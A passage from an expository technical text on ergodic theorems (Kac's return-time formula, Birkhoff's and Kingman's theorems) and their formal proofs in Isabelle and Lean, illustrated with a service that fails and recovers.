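For the service's FAULTY state with n = 0, this is 1/21 = 0.2/21 + 0.8/21. The first term on the right is the probability of starting OK and failing at the next step, and the second is the probability of starting FAULTY and staying FAULTY.

Applying the equation again and again gives

μ(E_n) = μ(D_{n+1}) + μ(D_{n+2}) + μ(D_{n+3}) + …

with nothing left over, because the sets E_n do not overlap and their measures must tend to zero in a finite space. Now add up these equations for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The left-hand sides add up to the measure of all points that ever reach A, which is 1 if T is ergodic and A has positive measure. On the right, D_1 appears once, D_2 twice and D_k exactly k times, so the total is the sum of k × μ(D_k), which is the integral of the return time over A. Dividing by μ(A) turns the integral into a mean.

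Many textbooks draw the proof as a skyscraper. Each D_k is the ground floor of a tower with k floors, D_k, T(D_k), …, T^(k−1)(D_k), and together the towers fill the space. The UCLA notes prove the formula this way for maps with a measurable inverse. The shift on runs has no inverse because it drops the first step, so a proof about runs should use the argument with preimages. Gouezel uses that argument, and avoids assuming a finite total measure by estimating how often orbits visit A. *Kac's Lemma and countable generators for actions of countable groups* (Meyerovitch and Weiss, 2024) extends the formula from one repeated map to actions of arbitrary countable groups.

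In Isabelle, the ergodic version concludes

`(∫⁺y. return_time_function A y ∂M) = emeasure M (space M)`

The integral is over the whole space, but it equals the integral over A because the return time is 0 outside A. The user still has to divide by the measure of A to get the mean return time.

For FAULTY, this gives the 21 steps that the transition table gave earlier, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 101.

An operator may be more interested in how often outages begin. Kac's formula gives this too if A is the set of runs that begin with an OK step followed by a FAULTY one. This set has measure 20/21 × 0.01 = 1/105, so an outage begins every 105 steps on average. In general, A can be any event of positive probability, including one that depends on many steps of the run.

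Gouezel also proves a version for quantities other than time. If we sum a quantity f over the steps from one visit to A until just before the next, the mean of this sum is the space average of f divided by μ(A). If the service handles 50 requests in each OK step and none in a FAULTY one, the space average is 50 × 20/21, so the service handles an average of 1,000 requests between one FAULTY step and the next.

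### What the mean return time leaves out

A new service starts in the state OK and takes 100 steps on average to fail for the first time. Kac's formula does not give this number, because it averages only over runs that start in FAULTY.

The wait for a first failure can differ greatly between systems with the same mean return time. The equations above also give the mean wait from a stationary start, counting a run that begins in A as a wait of 0:

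mean wait = μ(A) × (mean of r(r − 1) over A) / 2.

For the service, the mean of r(r − 1) is 4,000, and the mean wait is about 95 steps. A system that fails exactly every 21 steps also has a mean return time of 21, but its mean wait is only 10 steps. The waits differ because the service's return times vary. If return times vary widely enough, the mean wait is infinite even though the mean return time is finite.

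Without ergodicity, 1/μ(A) may not be the mean return time for any installation. Suppose half of all installations never fail and the other half behave like the service. FAULTY then has probability 1/42, so 1/μ(A) is 42 steps, but every installation that fails has a mean return time of 21. Gouezel's general version, `kac_formula_nonergodic`, gives the correct mean by replacing the measure of the whole space with the measure of the runs that ever reach A. Here that measure is 1/2, and dividing it by 1/42 gives 21.

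Even the general version averages over different kinds of installation. In the earlier example, where a coin toss decides whether an installation recovers with probability 0.2 or 0.04, both kinds reach FAULTY. The formula gives a mean of 1/0.124, or about 8 steps, while the two kinds have means of 21 and 5 steps respectively. The result is closer to 5 because the slower-recovering kind accounts for about four fifths of the runs that begin in FAULTY.

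### When the measure is infinite or leaks away

Poincaré's proof fails in infinite measure because infinitely many disjoint sets of equal positive measure can fit into the space. For example, counting measure on the integers, which gives each integer measure 1, is invariant for any random walk that moves up by 1 with a fixed probability and down by 1 otherwise. If the probability of moving up is 0.6, the walk returns to its starting point with probability only 0.8.

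If the walk moves up and down with equal probability, it is conservative and returns with probability 1. But the mean return time is infinite, by the infinite-measure version of Kac's formula. About 0.8% of walks have not returned after 10,000 steps, and about 0.08% after a million. A recurrence theorem for such a system is correct, but it does not guarantee timely recovery.

Poincaré's proof also fails if the model loses probability at each step. Suppose the service has probability ε = 10⁻⁶ of being decommissioned at any step, and the model drops runs that have ended. Each preimage then has 1 − ε times the measure of the one before. The measures of R, T⁻¹R, T⁻²R and so on add up to μ(R)/ε, so the argument shows only that μ(R) ≤ ε, meaning that at most one run in a million starts in A and never returns. But with probability 1 a run eventually ends, so it returns only finitely many times.

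The usual fix is to add a DECOMMISSIONED state so that the total probability stays 1. But this state is permanent, like DESTROYED, and has all the stationary probability. Although the theorem then applies, it gives no information about OK or FAULTY.

### No deadline

Poincaré's theorem gives no time by which a state must recur. It applies equally to a service that recovers with probability 0.2 per step and to one that recovers with probability 10⁻¹², which would stay down for a trillion steps on average.

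The earliest possible return time is a poor guide to the mean return time. *Local Periodic Orbit Penetration in Dynamical Systems* (2026) studies the first step at which a positive measure of points is back in the set. In an ergodic system this is at most 1/μ(A), but it can be far below the mean. The paper gives an example in which the earliest return takes one step while the mean return time grows exponentially with a parameter n. The same gap appears in fair coin tosses when A is the set of sequences that begin with 20 heads. Half of these sequences return to A after one step, because their 21st toss is also heads. The mean return time is 2²⁰, or about a million steps, so the other half take about two million on average.

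In 1934, Aleksandr Khinchin proved a theorem that limits the wait between likely returns. For a map that preserves a probability measure μ, and for any ε > 0, consider the steps n at which the probability of being in A both at the start and at step n is at least μ(A)² − ε. The gaps between such steps are bounded. If A is one state of a system that strictly alternates between two, and ε is less than 1/4, these are the even steps, so the gap is 2. The theorem gives no value for the bound in general. As the UCLA notes point out, it also does not describe how the points of A move in between, so the runs that are back in A may be different ones each time.

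Kac's formula gives the mean return time, which bounds the probability of a late return. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity exceeds t is at most its mean divided by t. The mean return time to FAULTY is 21 steps, so the probability that a FAULTY service takes more than 2,100 steps to return to FAULTY is at most 21/2,100, or 1%. The true probability for this service is about 10⁻¹⁰, but the bound holds for every ergodic system with the same μ(A).

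No such bound covers all the gaps in an endless run. For any given length, the runs that begin with a longer outage have positive measure, and the shift is ergodic, so by the dichotomy almost every run has infinitely many outages longer than that length. The service will almost surely recover from each of them, but only a change to the system, such as the earlier watchdog, can guarantee a limit on how long recovery takes.

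## Proving that a long-run average converges

Kac's formula gives an average gap of 21 steps between FAULTY steps, taken over all runs that begin in FAULTY. But an operator has only one run and wants to know what fraction of its steps will be FAULTY. Birkhoff's theorem gives this fraction for almost every run.

### What the theorem states

Let T preserve a probability measure μ, and let f be integrable, meaning that |f| has a finite integral. Then for almost every x,

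S_n f(x)/n → E(f | I)(x) as n → ∞,

where I is the invariant sigma-algebra and E(f | I) is the conditional expectation of f given I. In words, E(f | I)(x) is the best prediction of f for someone who knows which invariant sets x belongs to and nothing else. Formally, it is a function with two properties. It is measurable with respect to I, which forces it to take the same value at x and at Tx, and its integral over every invariant set equals the integral of f over that set. Any two functions with both properties agree at almost every point.

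For the two kinds of installation from the first section, if f is 1 on runs that begin in FAULTY and 0 on all others, then E(f | I) is 1/21 on every run of the first kind and 1/5 on every run of the second. Defining E(f | I) as the average of f over the part of the space that the orbit cannot leave would fail if each installation had its own recovery probability r, drawn from a continuous distribution. Each value of r would then have probability zero, so averaging over the installations with that value would mean dividing zero by zero. The two properties still determine E(f | I) in this case, and it equals 0.01/(0.01 + r).

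For every d, the set of points where E(f | I) is at least d is invariant, so if T is ergodic, the set has measure 0 or 1. E(f | I) is therefore constant almost everywhere. Since it has the same integral as f, the constant is the space average of f.

In the general Isabelle theorem, `birkhoff_theorem_AE_nonergodic`, the time average is `birkhoff_sum f n x / n` and the limit is `real_cond_exp M Invariants f x`, where M is the measure. In the ergodic version, `birkhoff_theorem_AE` in *Ergodicity*, the limit is the integral of f. In Lean, Atlas states the general theorem in the same way, using Mathlib's `birkhoffAverage`. This definition also takes a number system, such as the real numbers, as an argument, but Mathlib's *Birkhoff average* notes that the choice does not affect the value.

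An author who cannot prove ergodicity can still use the general version, in which the limit exists for almost every run and its mean over all runs is the space average. For the two kinds of installation, the space average is 0.124. By Markov's inequality, at most 0.124/0.25 of the installations, or just under half, are FAULTY more than a quarter of the time in the long run. An author can derive this bound without knowing how many kinds of installation there are.

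The theorem fixes f first, so the set of exceptional points may depend on f. Suppose T rotates a circle by an irrational fraction of a turn, and for a given point x, let f be 1 on the orbit of x and 0 elsewhere. The time average from x is 1, but the space average is 0 because the orbit is countable. Every x has such an f, so no starting point works for all f. A safety case can cover any countable list of failure conditions, but its author must write the list before looking at the run.

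Both libraries define the integral of a non-integrable function as 0, which can mislead a reader. If repair times have an infinite mean, a proof assistant will still accept a proof that their integral is at most 5. Birkhoff's theorem avoids this problem because the user has to prove integrability before applying it, but a statement about the space average alone needs a separate proof that the function is integrable.

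### Why the mean ergodic theorem is not enough

A Hilbert space is a space of vectors with lengths and angles. Let U be a linear map from such a space to itself that never makes a vector longer. Mathlib's *Von Neumann Mean Ergodic Theorem in a Hilbert Space* states that, for any vector f, the average of the first n terms of f, Uf, U²f and so on converges, as n grows, to the orthogonal projection of f onto the vectors that U leaves fixed.

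To apply this to a dynamical system, take the space L² of functions whose square has a finite integral, and let Uf(x) = f(Tx). The length of f is the square root of the integral of f², and U preserves it because T preserves the measure. The fixed vectors of U are the invariant functions, and projecting f onto them gives the conditional expectation E(f | I).

The limit is thus the same as in Birkhoff's theorem, but the kind of convergence differs. Convergence in L² means that the squared error, averaged over all runs, tends to zero. This can happen even if no single run converges. For example, suppose the runs are the points of the interval from 0 to 1. At step 1, the error is 1 on the whole interval. At steps 2 and 3, it is 1 on the left half and then on the right half, and 0 elsewhere. At steps 4 to 7, it is 1 on each quarter in turn, and so on. The mean squared error at step n is less than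 2/n, so it tends to zero. But every run has an error of 1 once in each pass over the interval, and there are infinitely many passes, so no run's error tends to zero.

Birkhoff's theorem shows that the time averages of an integrable function under a single measure-preserving map converge at almost every point. According to *Towards formalizing variation estimates for commuting transformations* (van Doorn, 2026), averages that combine two commuting maps were proved to converge in norm in 2007, but whether they converge at almost every point is still an open problem.

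### A proof through the maximal ergodic lemma

The maximal ergodic lemma, which Eberhard Hopf proved in 1954, states that the integral of f over E is at least 0, where E is the set of points x such that S_n f(x) is positive for at least one n ≥ 1.

Roughly, an orbit that starts in E can be followed until the running total of f first becomes positive. Every point in this block is also in E, because the total from that point to the end of the block is positive too. The visits to E therefore group into blocks with positive totals, so the average of f over E should not be negative.

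UCLA's notes turn this into a short proof due to Adriano Garsia. Let M_n(x) be the largest of the numbers 0, S_1 f(x), …, S_n f(x), and let E_n be the set where M_n is positive. For every k from 0 to n, M_n(Tx) is at least S_k f(Tx). Adding f(x) to both sides gives

f(x) + M_n(Tx) ≥ f(x) + S_k f(Tx) = S_{k+1} f(x).

So f(x) + M_n(Tx) is at least as large as each of S_1 f(x), …, S_n f(x). If x is in E_n, the largest of these is M_n(x), and therefore

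f(x) ≥ M_n(x) − M_n(Tx) for every x in E_n.

For example, suppose that n = 2 and f takes the values −1, 3 and −5 at x, Tx and T²x. Then M_2(x) = 2 and M_2(Tx) = 3, so the inequality becomes −1 ≥ 2 − 3.

We now integrate the inequality over E_n. M_n is 0 outside E_n, so its integral over E_n equals its integral over the whole space. M_n(Tx) is never negative, so its integral over E_n is at most its integral over the whole space. Because T preserves the measure, M_n(x) and M_n(Tx) have the same integral over the whole space. So the integral of f over E_n is at least 0. As n grows, the sets E_n grow to E, and the dominated convergence theorem gives the same result for E.

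The lemma is more useful in the form of an inequality. Let f*(x) be the largest time average of f from x (strictly, the supremum of S_n f(x)/n over all n ≥ 1), and let A be an invariant set. Applying the lemma to the function that equals f − b on A and 0 elsewhere gives

b × μ(A ∩ {f* > b}) ≤ the integral of f over A ∩ {f* > b}.

For the service, let A be the whole space, b = 1/2, and f = 1 on runs that begin in FAULTY and 0 on all others. With a stationary start, the probability that the service has at some point been FAULTY for more than half of its steps so far is at most (1/21)/(1/2), or about 9.5%. A separate calculation from the transition table gives a probability of about 8.6%. The bound covers all steps of an endless run at once, which a union bound over the steps would not do.

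To prove convergence, let a < b, and let A be the set of points whose time averages have a lower limit less than a and an upper limit greater than b. Dropping the first step of a run changes neither limit, so A is invariant. Every point of A has f* > b, so the inequality shows that the integral of f over A is at least b × μ(A). The same argument applied to −f shows that this integral is at most a × μ(A). Since a < b, μ(A) must be 0.

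For the service with a = 0.04 and b = 0.06, A contains the runs whose FAULTY fraction keeps falling below 4% and rising above 6%. If A had positive probability, a run chosen from it would begin in FAULTY with probability both at least 6% and at most 4%.

Repeating this for all pairs of rational numbers a < b covers every run whose averages have different lower and upper limits. There are countably many pairs, so these runs together have measure zero. The averages therefore converge almost everywhere to a possibly infinite limit f̄. Fatou's lemma, which bounds the integral of a limit of non-negative functions, shows that the integral of |f̄| is at most that of |f|, so f̄ is finite almost everywhere.

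This step is easy to get wrong. Harvard's *Ergodic theorem* justifies it by asserting that |S_n f/n| is at most |f|, which is false. A run of the service that starts OK and later fails is a counterexample, since f is 0 at that run but later averages are positive. The conclusion is still correct, but a proof assistant would have rejected the argument.

The last step is to identify the limit. If f is bounded, its time averages have the same bound, so the integral of |S_n f/n − f̄| tends to 0. For any integrable f, there is a bounded function g that makes the integral of |f − g| as small as we like. Averaging along orbits does not increase this integral, so the same convergence holds for every integrable f. For every invariant set A and every n, S_n f/n and f have the same integral over A, so f̄ and f do too. Since f̄ is also invariant, it must be E(f | I).

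### The proof in Isabelle

Gouëzel's *Invariants* follows an argument from a textbook by Anatole Katok and Boris Hasselblatt. The argument uses the same kind of maximum as Garsia's proof but starts from the conditional expectation, so it does not have to identify the limit at the end.

Take an integrable function g, and let G_n(x) be the largest of 0, S_1 g(x), …, S_n g(x). Let A now be the set of points where the sums S_n g(x) have no upper bound. This set is invariant, and

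G_{n+1}(x) − G_n(Tx) = max(−G_n(Tx), g(x)).

On A, G_n(Tx) tends to infinity, so the right-hand side eventually equals g(x). Its absolute value is at most |g(x)|, so by dominated convergence its integral over A tends to the integral of g over A. Because T preserves the measure and A is invariant, the left-hand side has the same integral over A as G_{n+1} − G_n, which is never negative. So the integral of g over A is at least 0.

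Now choose ε > 0 and let g = f − E(f | I) − ε. Over the invariant set A, the integrals of f and E(f | I) cancel, leaving −ε × μ(A). This cannot be negative, so μ(A) = 0. For almost every x, the sums S_n g(x) therefore stay below some number C that may depend on x, and dividing by n gives

S_n f(x)/n ≤ E(f | I)(x) + ε + C/n.

Letting n tend to infinity and then ε tend to 0 shows that the upper limit of the averages is at most E(f | I). The same argument applied to −f shows that the lower limit is at least E(f | I), which completes the proof.

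Gouëzel explains the proof in a comment before the formal version. The comment refers to lemmas called `birkhoff_lemma1` and `birkhoff_lemma`, but the file calls them `birkhoff_aux1` and `birkhoff_aux2`. Isabelle doesn't catch the mismatch because it doesn't check comments.

### A proof by approximation

In December 2025, Reis planned a proof for Mathlib that starts with functions for which convergence is easy to prove, then extends the result to all integrable functions. The integrable functions form the space L¹, in which the distance between f and g is the integral of |f − g|.

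Convergence is immediate for an invariant function, since all its time averages equal the function itself. It is also easy to prove for a coboundary, a function of the form h(x) − h(Tx). Its Birkhoff sum telescopes to h(x) − h(Tⁿx), so if h is bounded, the time averages converge to 0. For example, if h is 1 when the service is FAULTY and 0 when it is OK, then h(x) − h(Tx) is −1 at the last step before an outage, 1 at the last step of an outage and 0 otherwise. Each outage must end before the next begins, so the −1s and 1s alternate and the sum stays between −1 and 1.

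If h is only integrable, one also needs h(Tⁿx)/n to tend to 0. Because T preserves the measure, for any ε > 0 the probabilities that |h(Tⁿx)| exceeds εn add up to at most the integral of |h| divided by ε. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, for almost every x, |h(Tⁿx)| exceeds εn for only finitely many n.

Sums of invariant functions and coboundaries are dense in L¹, meaning that they come arbitrarily close to every integrable function. To prove it, work first in L² and write ⟨f, g⟩ for the integral of f × g. Suppose f is orthogonal to every coboundary, so that ⟨f, h⟩ = ⟨f, Uh⟩ for every h. Taking h = f gives ⟨f, Uf⟩ = ‖f‖², and because U preserves lengths,

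‖f − Uf‖² = ‖f‖² − 2⟨f, Uf⟩ + ‖Uf‖² = 0.

So f is invariant. If f is also orthogonal to every invariant function, it is orthogonal to itself and is therefore 0. This makes the sums dense in L². They are also dense in L¹, because square-integrable functions are dense in L¹ and, on a probability space, the L¹ distance is at most the L² distance.

The last step is to show that the functions with convergent averages form a closed set. Let Ω_f(x) measure how far apart the time averages of f remain: it is the upper limit of |S_m f(x)/m − S_n f(x)/n| as m and n both tend to infinity. The averages converge exactly when Ω_f(x) = 0. If the averages of g converge almost everywhere, then for almost every x,

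Ω_f(x) ≤ Ω_{f−g}(x) + Ω_g(x) = Ω_{f−g}(x),

and Ω_{f−g}(x) is at most twice the largest time average of |f − g|. By the inequality from the previous proof, the set where Ω_f exceeds 2α therefore has measure at most (1/α) times the distance between f and g. With α = 0.01 and a distance of 0.00001, at most one run in a thousand has averages that keep moving by more than 0.02. But g can be as close to f as we like, so the measure is in fact zero. Taking α = 1/k for every whole number k shows that Ω_f is 0 almost everywhere.

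This proof shows why Birkhoff's theorem is harder than von Neumann's. Both can use the same dense set of functions. In L², extending convergence from that set to all functions takes one line, because averaging never increases the norm of f − g. Extending pointwise convergence requires the maximal inequality, because a small integral of |f − g| does not by itself bound the averages along an orbit. *Local stability of ergodic averages* (2007) also uses the maximal theorem, reducing Birkhoff's theorem to functions in L² to extract explicit bounds.

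The last step of the proof is awkward to state in Lean. Mathlib's `Tendsto` requires a limit, and no limit appears in this proof. `CauchySeq` can't be assumed because it is the property still to be proved. Reis therefore suggested adding Ω to Mathlib.

### What formalization makes hard

In a proof assistant, the user has to prove that each set of measure zero doesn't affect the result, whereas on paper one can usually ignore such sets.

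Measurability is one difficulty in Lean, because an integrable function in Mathlib need not be measurable, so a set such as {f* > b} may not be measurable either. The problem doesn't arise in Isabelle, where integrability includes measurability. Reis found that some steps of the Lean proof needed strictly measurable sets, and suggested enlarging the sigma-algebra to include every subset of a set of measure zero. This makes the function measurable, but one must check that both sides of the theorem keep their meaning. Butterley later avoided changing the sigma-algebra by replacing the function with a measurable version.

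Invariance raises a similar problem. Some authors call a set A invariant if T⁻¹A = A, and others allow the two sets to differ by a set of measure zero. Gouëzel proves that the choice hardly matters. If A is invariant in the looser sense, let B be the set of points whose orbits visit A infinitely often. B differs from A only by a set of measure zero, and it is exactly invariant because removing the first point of an orbit doesn't change whether the orbit visits A infinitely often.

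Making a function exactly invariant takes more care. Suppose f(Tx) = f(x) for almost every x, and call a point good if f is constant along its whole orbit. Gouëzel keeps f unchanged at good points and gives every other point the value that f takes once the orbit reaches a good point, or a fixed arbitrary constant if it never does. Setting f to 0 at all the other points may not make it invariant, because T can map one of them to a good point where f is not 0.

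Marco Lenci, who worked on the Lean project, thought Katok and Hasselblatt's proof convenient because it defines the exceptional set by a formula, and until the last few lines one can argue about a particular point outside that set instead of about "almost every" point.

The proof through the maximal ergodic lemma and the Isabelle proof both rely on the order of the real numbers, so neither applies directly to vector-valued functions. If f has finitely many components, such as the readings of five sensors, one can apply the theorem for real-valued functions to each component. This does not work directly for values in an infinite-dimensional space, such as the temperature at every point of a rod.

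Gouëzel's solution for Lean, described in 2023, is to approximate f. Assume first that T is ergodic. For any ε > 0, one can write f as v + g, where the integral of ‖v‖ is at most ε and g takes only finitely many values a_1, …, a_k, on sets s_1, …, s_k. The time averages of g converge because, by the theorem for real-valued functions, the fraction of time spent in each s_i converges. The length of the average of v is at most the average of ‖v‖, which tends to the integral of ‖v‖, which is at most ε. So the averages of f eventually stay within about 2ε of each other. Taking ε to be 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on shows that they form a Cauchy sequence, which converges if the space is complete.

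Without ergodicity, the averages of ‖v‖ tend to a conditional expectation that is small only on average. It exceeds √ε on a set of measure at most √ε. For ε = 2⁻ⁿ, these measures have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma almost every point lies in only finitely many of these sets. Kudryashov had tried to fill in the details and missed this step.

The simpler argument is enough for the vector-valued strong law of large numbers that Gouëzel added to Mathlib in 2023, because each limit is a constant when the draws are independent and have the same distribution. The strong law is a special case of Birkhoff's theorem, where T is the shift on infinite sequences of draws and f is the first draw. The averages converge by Birkhoff's theorem, and UCLA's notes use the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law to show that their limit is constant. This constant is the mean of a single draw.

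### Applying the theorem to the service

Applying `birkhoff_theorem_AE` to the service first requires a proof that the runs with a stationary start, together with the shift, satisfy the assumptions of the locale `ergodic_pmpt`. Let f be 1 if the run begins in FAULTY and 0 otherwise. This function is bounded and measurable, hence integrable, and its integral is the stationary probability of FAULTY. The theorem then shows that almost every run spends 1/21 of its time FAULTY, which the transition table alone could not show. By the earlier argument about starting states, the same is true of almost every run that starts OK.

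The function f can depend on any number of steps of the run. Suppose a contract limits the share of outages that last more than ten steps. Let f be 1 if an outage begins at the second step of the run, and let g be 1 if that outage also lasts more than ten steps. Their space averages are 1/105 and 0.8¹⁰/105. Dividing the long-run average of g by that of f shows that in almost every run, 0.8¹⁰ or about 10.7% of outages last more than ten steps. The exceptional sets of runs for f and g may differ, but their union still has measure zero.

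Convergence means that for any tolerance δ > 0, there is a step N after which the FAULTY fraction stays within δ of 1/21. N depends on the run. A run may begin with a million FAULTY steps, and no single N works for almost every run, so guaranteeing this closeness by a fixed step requires a bound on the speed of convergence.

### Further results in Isabelle

Isabelle also has two theorems on convergence in L¹, `birkhoff_theorem_L1_nonergodic` and `birkhoff_theorem_L1`. Convergence in L¹ means that the distance between the time average and its limit, averaged over all runs, tends to 0. This does not follow from convergence at almost every point. Suppose the error is n on a set of probability 1/n and 0 elsewhere, and these sets shrink to a single point. The error tends to 0 at every other point, but its mean is always 1. If an operator pays a penalty proportional to the gap between its average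 cost and the promised one, for example, the L¹ version is needed to show that the expected penalty tends to 0. Gouëzel derives this version from Scheffé's lemma, which needs only convergence almost everywhere and a bound on the integrals, because the alternative of cutting off large values was more tedious to formalize.

Another lemma, `limit_foTn_over_n`, shows that f(Tⁿx)/n tends to 0 for almost every x if the change f(Tx) − f(x) is integrable, even if f itself is not. For example, a stationary queue that gains or loses at most ten requests per step may have infinite mean length, but its length after n steps, divided by n, still tends to 0, so requests leave at the same long-run rate as they arrive. Birkhoff's theorem shows that the length divided by n has a limit. Poincaré's theorem shows that the queue is infinitely often no longer than some fixed k. At those times the length divided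 by n is at most k/n, so the limit must be 0.

Coboundaries also reappear. Given any positive function B, however small, Gouëzel proves that every integrable f can be written as

f(x) = g(x) + u(x) − u(Tx),

where g differs from E(f | I) by at most B almost everywhere. An engineer can think of u as the balance of an account that smooths out an irregular cost f, leaving a nearly constant charge g at each step. The balance need not be bounded or even have a finite mean.

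For systems with several regimes, `Invariants_cond_exp_induced_map` strengthens the previous section's result about totals between visits. It shows that within each regime, the mean total of f from one visit to A to the next is the long-run average of f multiplied by the mean return time. Suppose both kinds of installation handle 50 requests in each OK step. The kind that is FAULTY 1/21 of the time handles an average of 1,000 requests between FAULTY steps, and the kind that is FAULTY 1/5 of the time handles an average of 50 × 4/5 × 5 = 200.

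The remaining results concern totals instead of averages. A skew product adds a running total y to the state x, sending (x, y) to (Tx, y + f(x)). Gouëzel proves that this map is conservative if E(f | I) = 0, even though the space has infinite measure because the total can be any real number. For example, suppose a clock's error at each tick comes from a stationary process with mean zero in every regime. The accumulated error then almost surely returns infinitely often to within any given tolerance of its starting value, but nothing limits how large it gets in between.

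The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a set C of positive measure never returns to itself, so that its preimages do not overlap. By Birkhoff's theorem, the total after n steps is usually smaller than rn, where r can be as small as we like. Most of each of the first n preimages must then lie in a strip of height about 2rn. But the total measure of these parts is proportional to n, so if r is small enough, they cannot fit in the strip without overlapping.

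Gouëzel uses this to show how time averages move around their limit. In the ergodic case, for any e > 0, almost every run has infinitely many n at which S_n f lies between nm and nm + e, where m is the space average of f, and infinitely many at which it lies between nm − e and nm. For the service, S_n f is the number of FAULTY steps in the first n, and nm is n/21. Because the count is a whole number, it differs from n/21 by a multiple of 1/21, so if it is within 1/50 of n/21 it must equal n/21. Almost every run therefore infinitely often reaches a point where exactly 1/21 of its steps so far have been FAULTY. An author can prove that the fraction eventually stays below any given number larger than 1/21, but not that it eventually stays below 1/21 itself.

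The same fact rules out slow growth. By `birkhoff_positive_average`, if the sums S_n f tend to infinity in almost every run of an ergodic system, the space average of f is positive. Suppose a service writes and deletes data at each step, and the net changes come from a stationary and ergodic process. If its disk usage tends to infinity in almost every run, the usage must grow in proportion to n rather than √n. Birkhoff's theorem alone would allow the slower growth, because √n/n tends to 0. The result is a form of Atkinson's lemma, and Gouëzel notes its importance for random products of matrices.

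## Proving growth rates with Kingman's subadditive theorem

Birkhoff's theorem applies to quantities that add up exactly along a run, such as the number of FAULTY steps. Error growth in a system with several variables often does not add up this way. Suppose one step doubles an error in temperature and halves an error in pressure, and the next step does the reverse. Each step can double an error, but the two together leave every error unchanged. On a logarithmic scale, the amplification over both steps is at most the sum of the amplifications over each step, and here it is strictly less. Kingman's theorem shows that such quantities still have a long-run growth rate.

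### Fekete's lemma

Fekete's lemma is the non-random case of Kingman's theorem. If a(m+n) ≤ a(m) + a(n) for all m, n ≥ 1, then a(n)/n converges to the infimum (greatest lower bound) of the values a(m)/m.

To prove it, fix m and divide n by m, so that n = qm + r with r < m. Using the inequality repeatedly gives

a(n) ≤ q × a(m) + a(r),

where the last term is absent if r = 0. Now divide by n and let n grow. The ratio q/n tends to 1/m, and a(r)/n tends to 0 because a(r) has fewer than m possible values. So the upper limit of a(n)/n is at most a(m)/m. This holds for every m, so the upper limit is at most the infimum. No a(n)/n is below the infimum, so the sequence converges to it.

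For example, if an order of n parts costs 5 + 2n, one large order never costs more than two smaller ones for the same total number of parts, because the buyer pays the fixed fee of 5 only once. The cost per part tends to 2 as n grows, and the cost per part of any order is an upper bound on this limit.

### Subadditive cocycles

In a random system, the amplification also depends on the run. Gouëzel, in *Theory Kingman*, calls u a `subcocycle` if u(n, x) is an integrable function of x for every n, and

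u(n+m, x) ≤ u(n, x) + u(m, Tⁿx)

for all n, m and x. The second term on the right starts at Tⁿx because the last m steps begin where the first n steps ended. For a Birkhoff sum, the two sides are equal.

The main example is a product of matrices. Suppose that each step of a run multiplies a vector of errors by a matrix A(x), which depends on the current point x. After n steps, the total effect is

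P(n, x) = A(Tⁿ⁻¹x) … A(Tx) A(x).

The norm ‖P‖ is the largest factor by which P can lengthen a vector. Since P(n+m, x) = P(m, Tⁿx) P(n, x), the function u(n, x) = ln ‖P(n, x)‖ satisfies the inequality. Furstenberg and Kesten used this property in 1960 to find the growth rate of random matrix products, and Kingman generalised their proof, according to *Limit theorems for a strongly irreducible product of independent random matrices* (2024).

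The user still has to prove that ln ‖P(n, x)‖ is integrable. Integrability follows if the system has finitely many matrices and all are invertible, because the logarithm is then bounded for each n.

Gouëzel also proves that the maximum of two subcocycles is a subcocycle. If u and v are the logarithms of the amplification in two subsystems, their maximum describes whichever subsystem has amplified more. In almost every run, the maximum grows at the larger of the two individual rates. Averaging each rate over runs before comparing them can understate this growth. Suppose that in half of all installations u grows at rate 1 and v at rate −1, and in the other half the reverse. Each has a mean rate of 0, but the maximum grows at rate 1 in every installation.

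### What Isabelle proves

Let the asymptotic average of u be the infimum over n ≥ 1 of the integral of u(n, x)/n. Because T preserves the measure, the integrals of u(n, x) form a subadditive sequence, so by Fekete's lemma the asymptotic average is also the limit of the integral of u(n, x)/n as n grows. Isabelle has four main versions of Kingman's theorem, and in each u(n, x)/n converges for almost every x.

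| Isabelle theorem | Assumptions on T and u | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| `kingman_theorem_AE_nonergodic_ereal` | T preserves a finite measure | u(n, x)/n converges to an invariant limit, finite or minus infinity |
| `kingman_theorem_nonergodic` | Also, the asymptotic average is above minus infinity | The limit is finite and integrable, and convergence also holds in L¹ |
| `kingman_theorem_AE_ereal` | T is ergodic and preserves a probability measure | The limit is the asymptotic average, finite or minus infinity |
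| `kingman_theorem` | Also, the asymptotic average is above minus infinity | The limit is the asymptotic average, and convergence also holds in L¹ |

A limit of minus infinity means that the quantity shrinks faster than any exponential. For example, Newton's method for solving equations roughly squares a small error at each step, so the logarithm of the error is about −c × 2ⁿ for some c > 0, which still tends to minus infinity when divided by n. L¹ convergence is impossible if the asymptotic average is minus infinity, because the means of u(n, x)/n have no finite limit.

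The meaning of a growth rate in an Isabelle proof depends on the type of number used. `subcocycle_avg_ereal` is the asymptotic average as an extended real number, which can be minus infinity. `subcocycle_avg` is the same average converted to an ordinary real number, and Isabelle converts minus infinity to 0. So if `subcocycle_avg u = 0`, the error may neither grow nor shrink exponentially, or it may shrink faster than any exponential. The limit function `subcocycle_lim_ereal` similarly defaults to 0 everywhere if u(n, x)/n has no suitable limit, which can happen if u is not a subcocycle.

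### The proof

Gouëzel writes that Kingman's theorem has no really easy proof, and follows the one in Steele's *Kingman's subadditive ergodic theorem* (1989). The proof first assumes that u(1, x) ≤ 0 for every x, so u(n, x) ≤ 0 for every n ≥ 1. Let l(x) be the lower limit of u(n, x)/n. The aim is to show that the upper limit is at most l(x).

The function l is constant along almost every orbit. Subadditivity gives u(n+1, x) ≤ u(1, x) + u(n, Tx), and dividing by n and taking lower limits gives l(x) ≤ l(Tx). So for any c, the set {l > c} is contained in its preimage under T. Because T preserves a finite measure, the two sets differ only by a set of measure zero. Applying this to every rational c shows that l(Tx) = l(x) for almost every x.

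Suppose for now that l is finite, and choose ε > 0. Since l(x) is a lower limit, every x has some n for which u(n, x) < n(l(x) + ε), but this n may be very large. Fix N, and call x good if some n ≤ N satisfies the inequality and bad otherwise.

Now follow the orbit of x. At a good point, jump ahead by an n that works. At a bad point, move one step. By subadditivity, u over the whole stretch is at most the sum of its values over the pieces. A jump of length t contributes less than t(l(x) + ε), because l has not changed along the orbit. A single step from a bad point contributes at most 0, and so does an unfinished jump at the end. Therefore

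u(n, x) ≤ n(l(x) + ε) + |l(x) + ε| × (N + the number of bad points among the first n).

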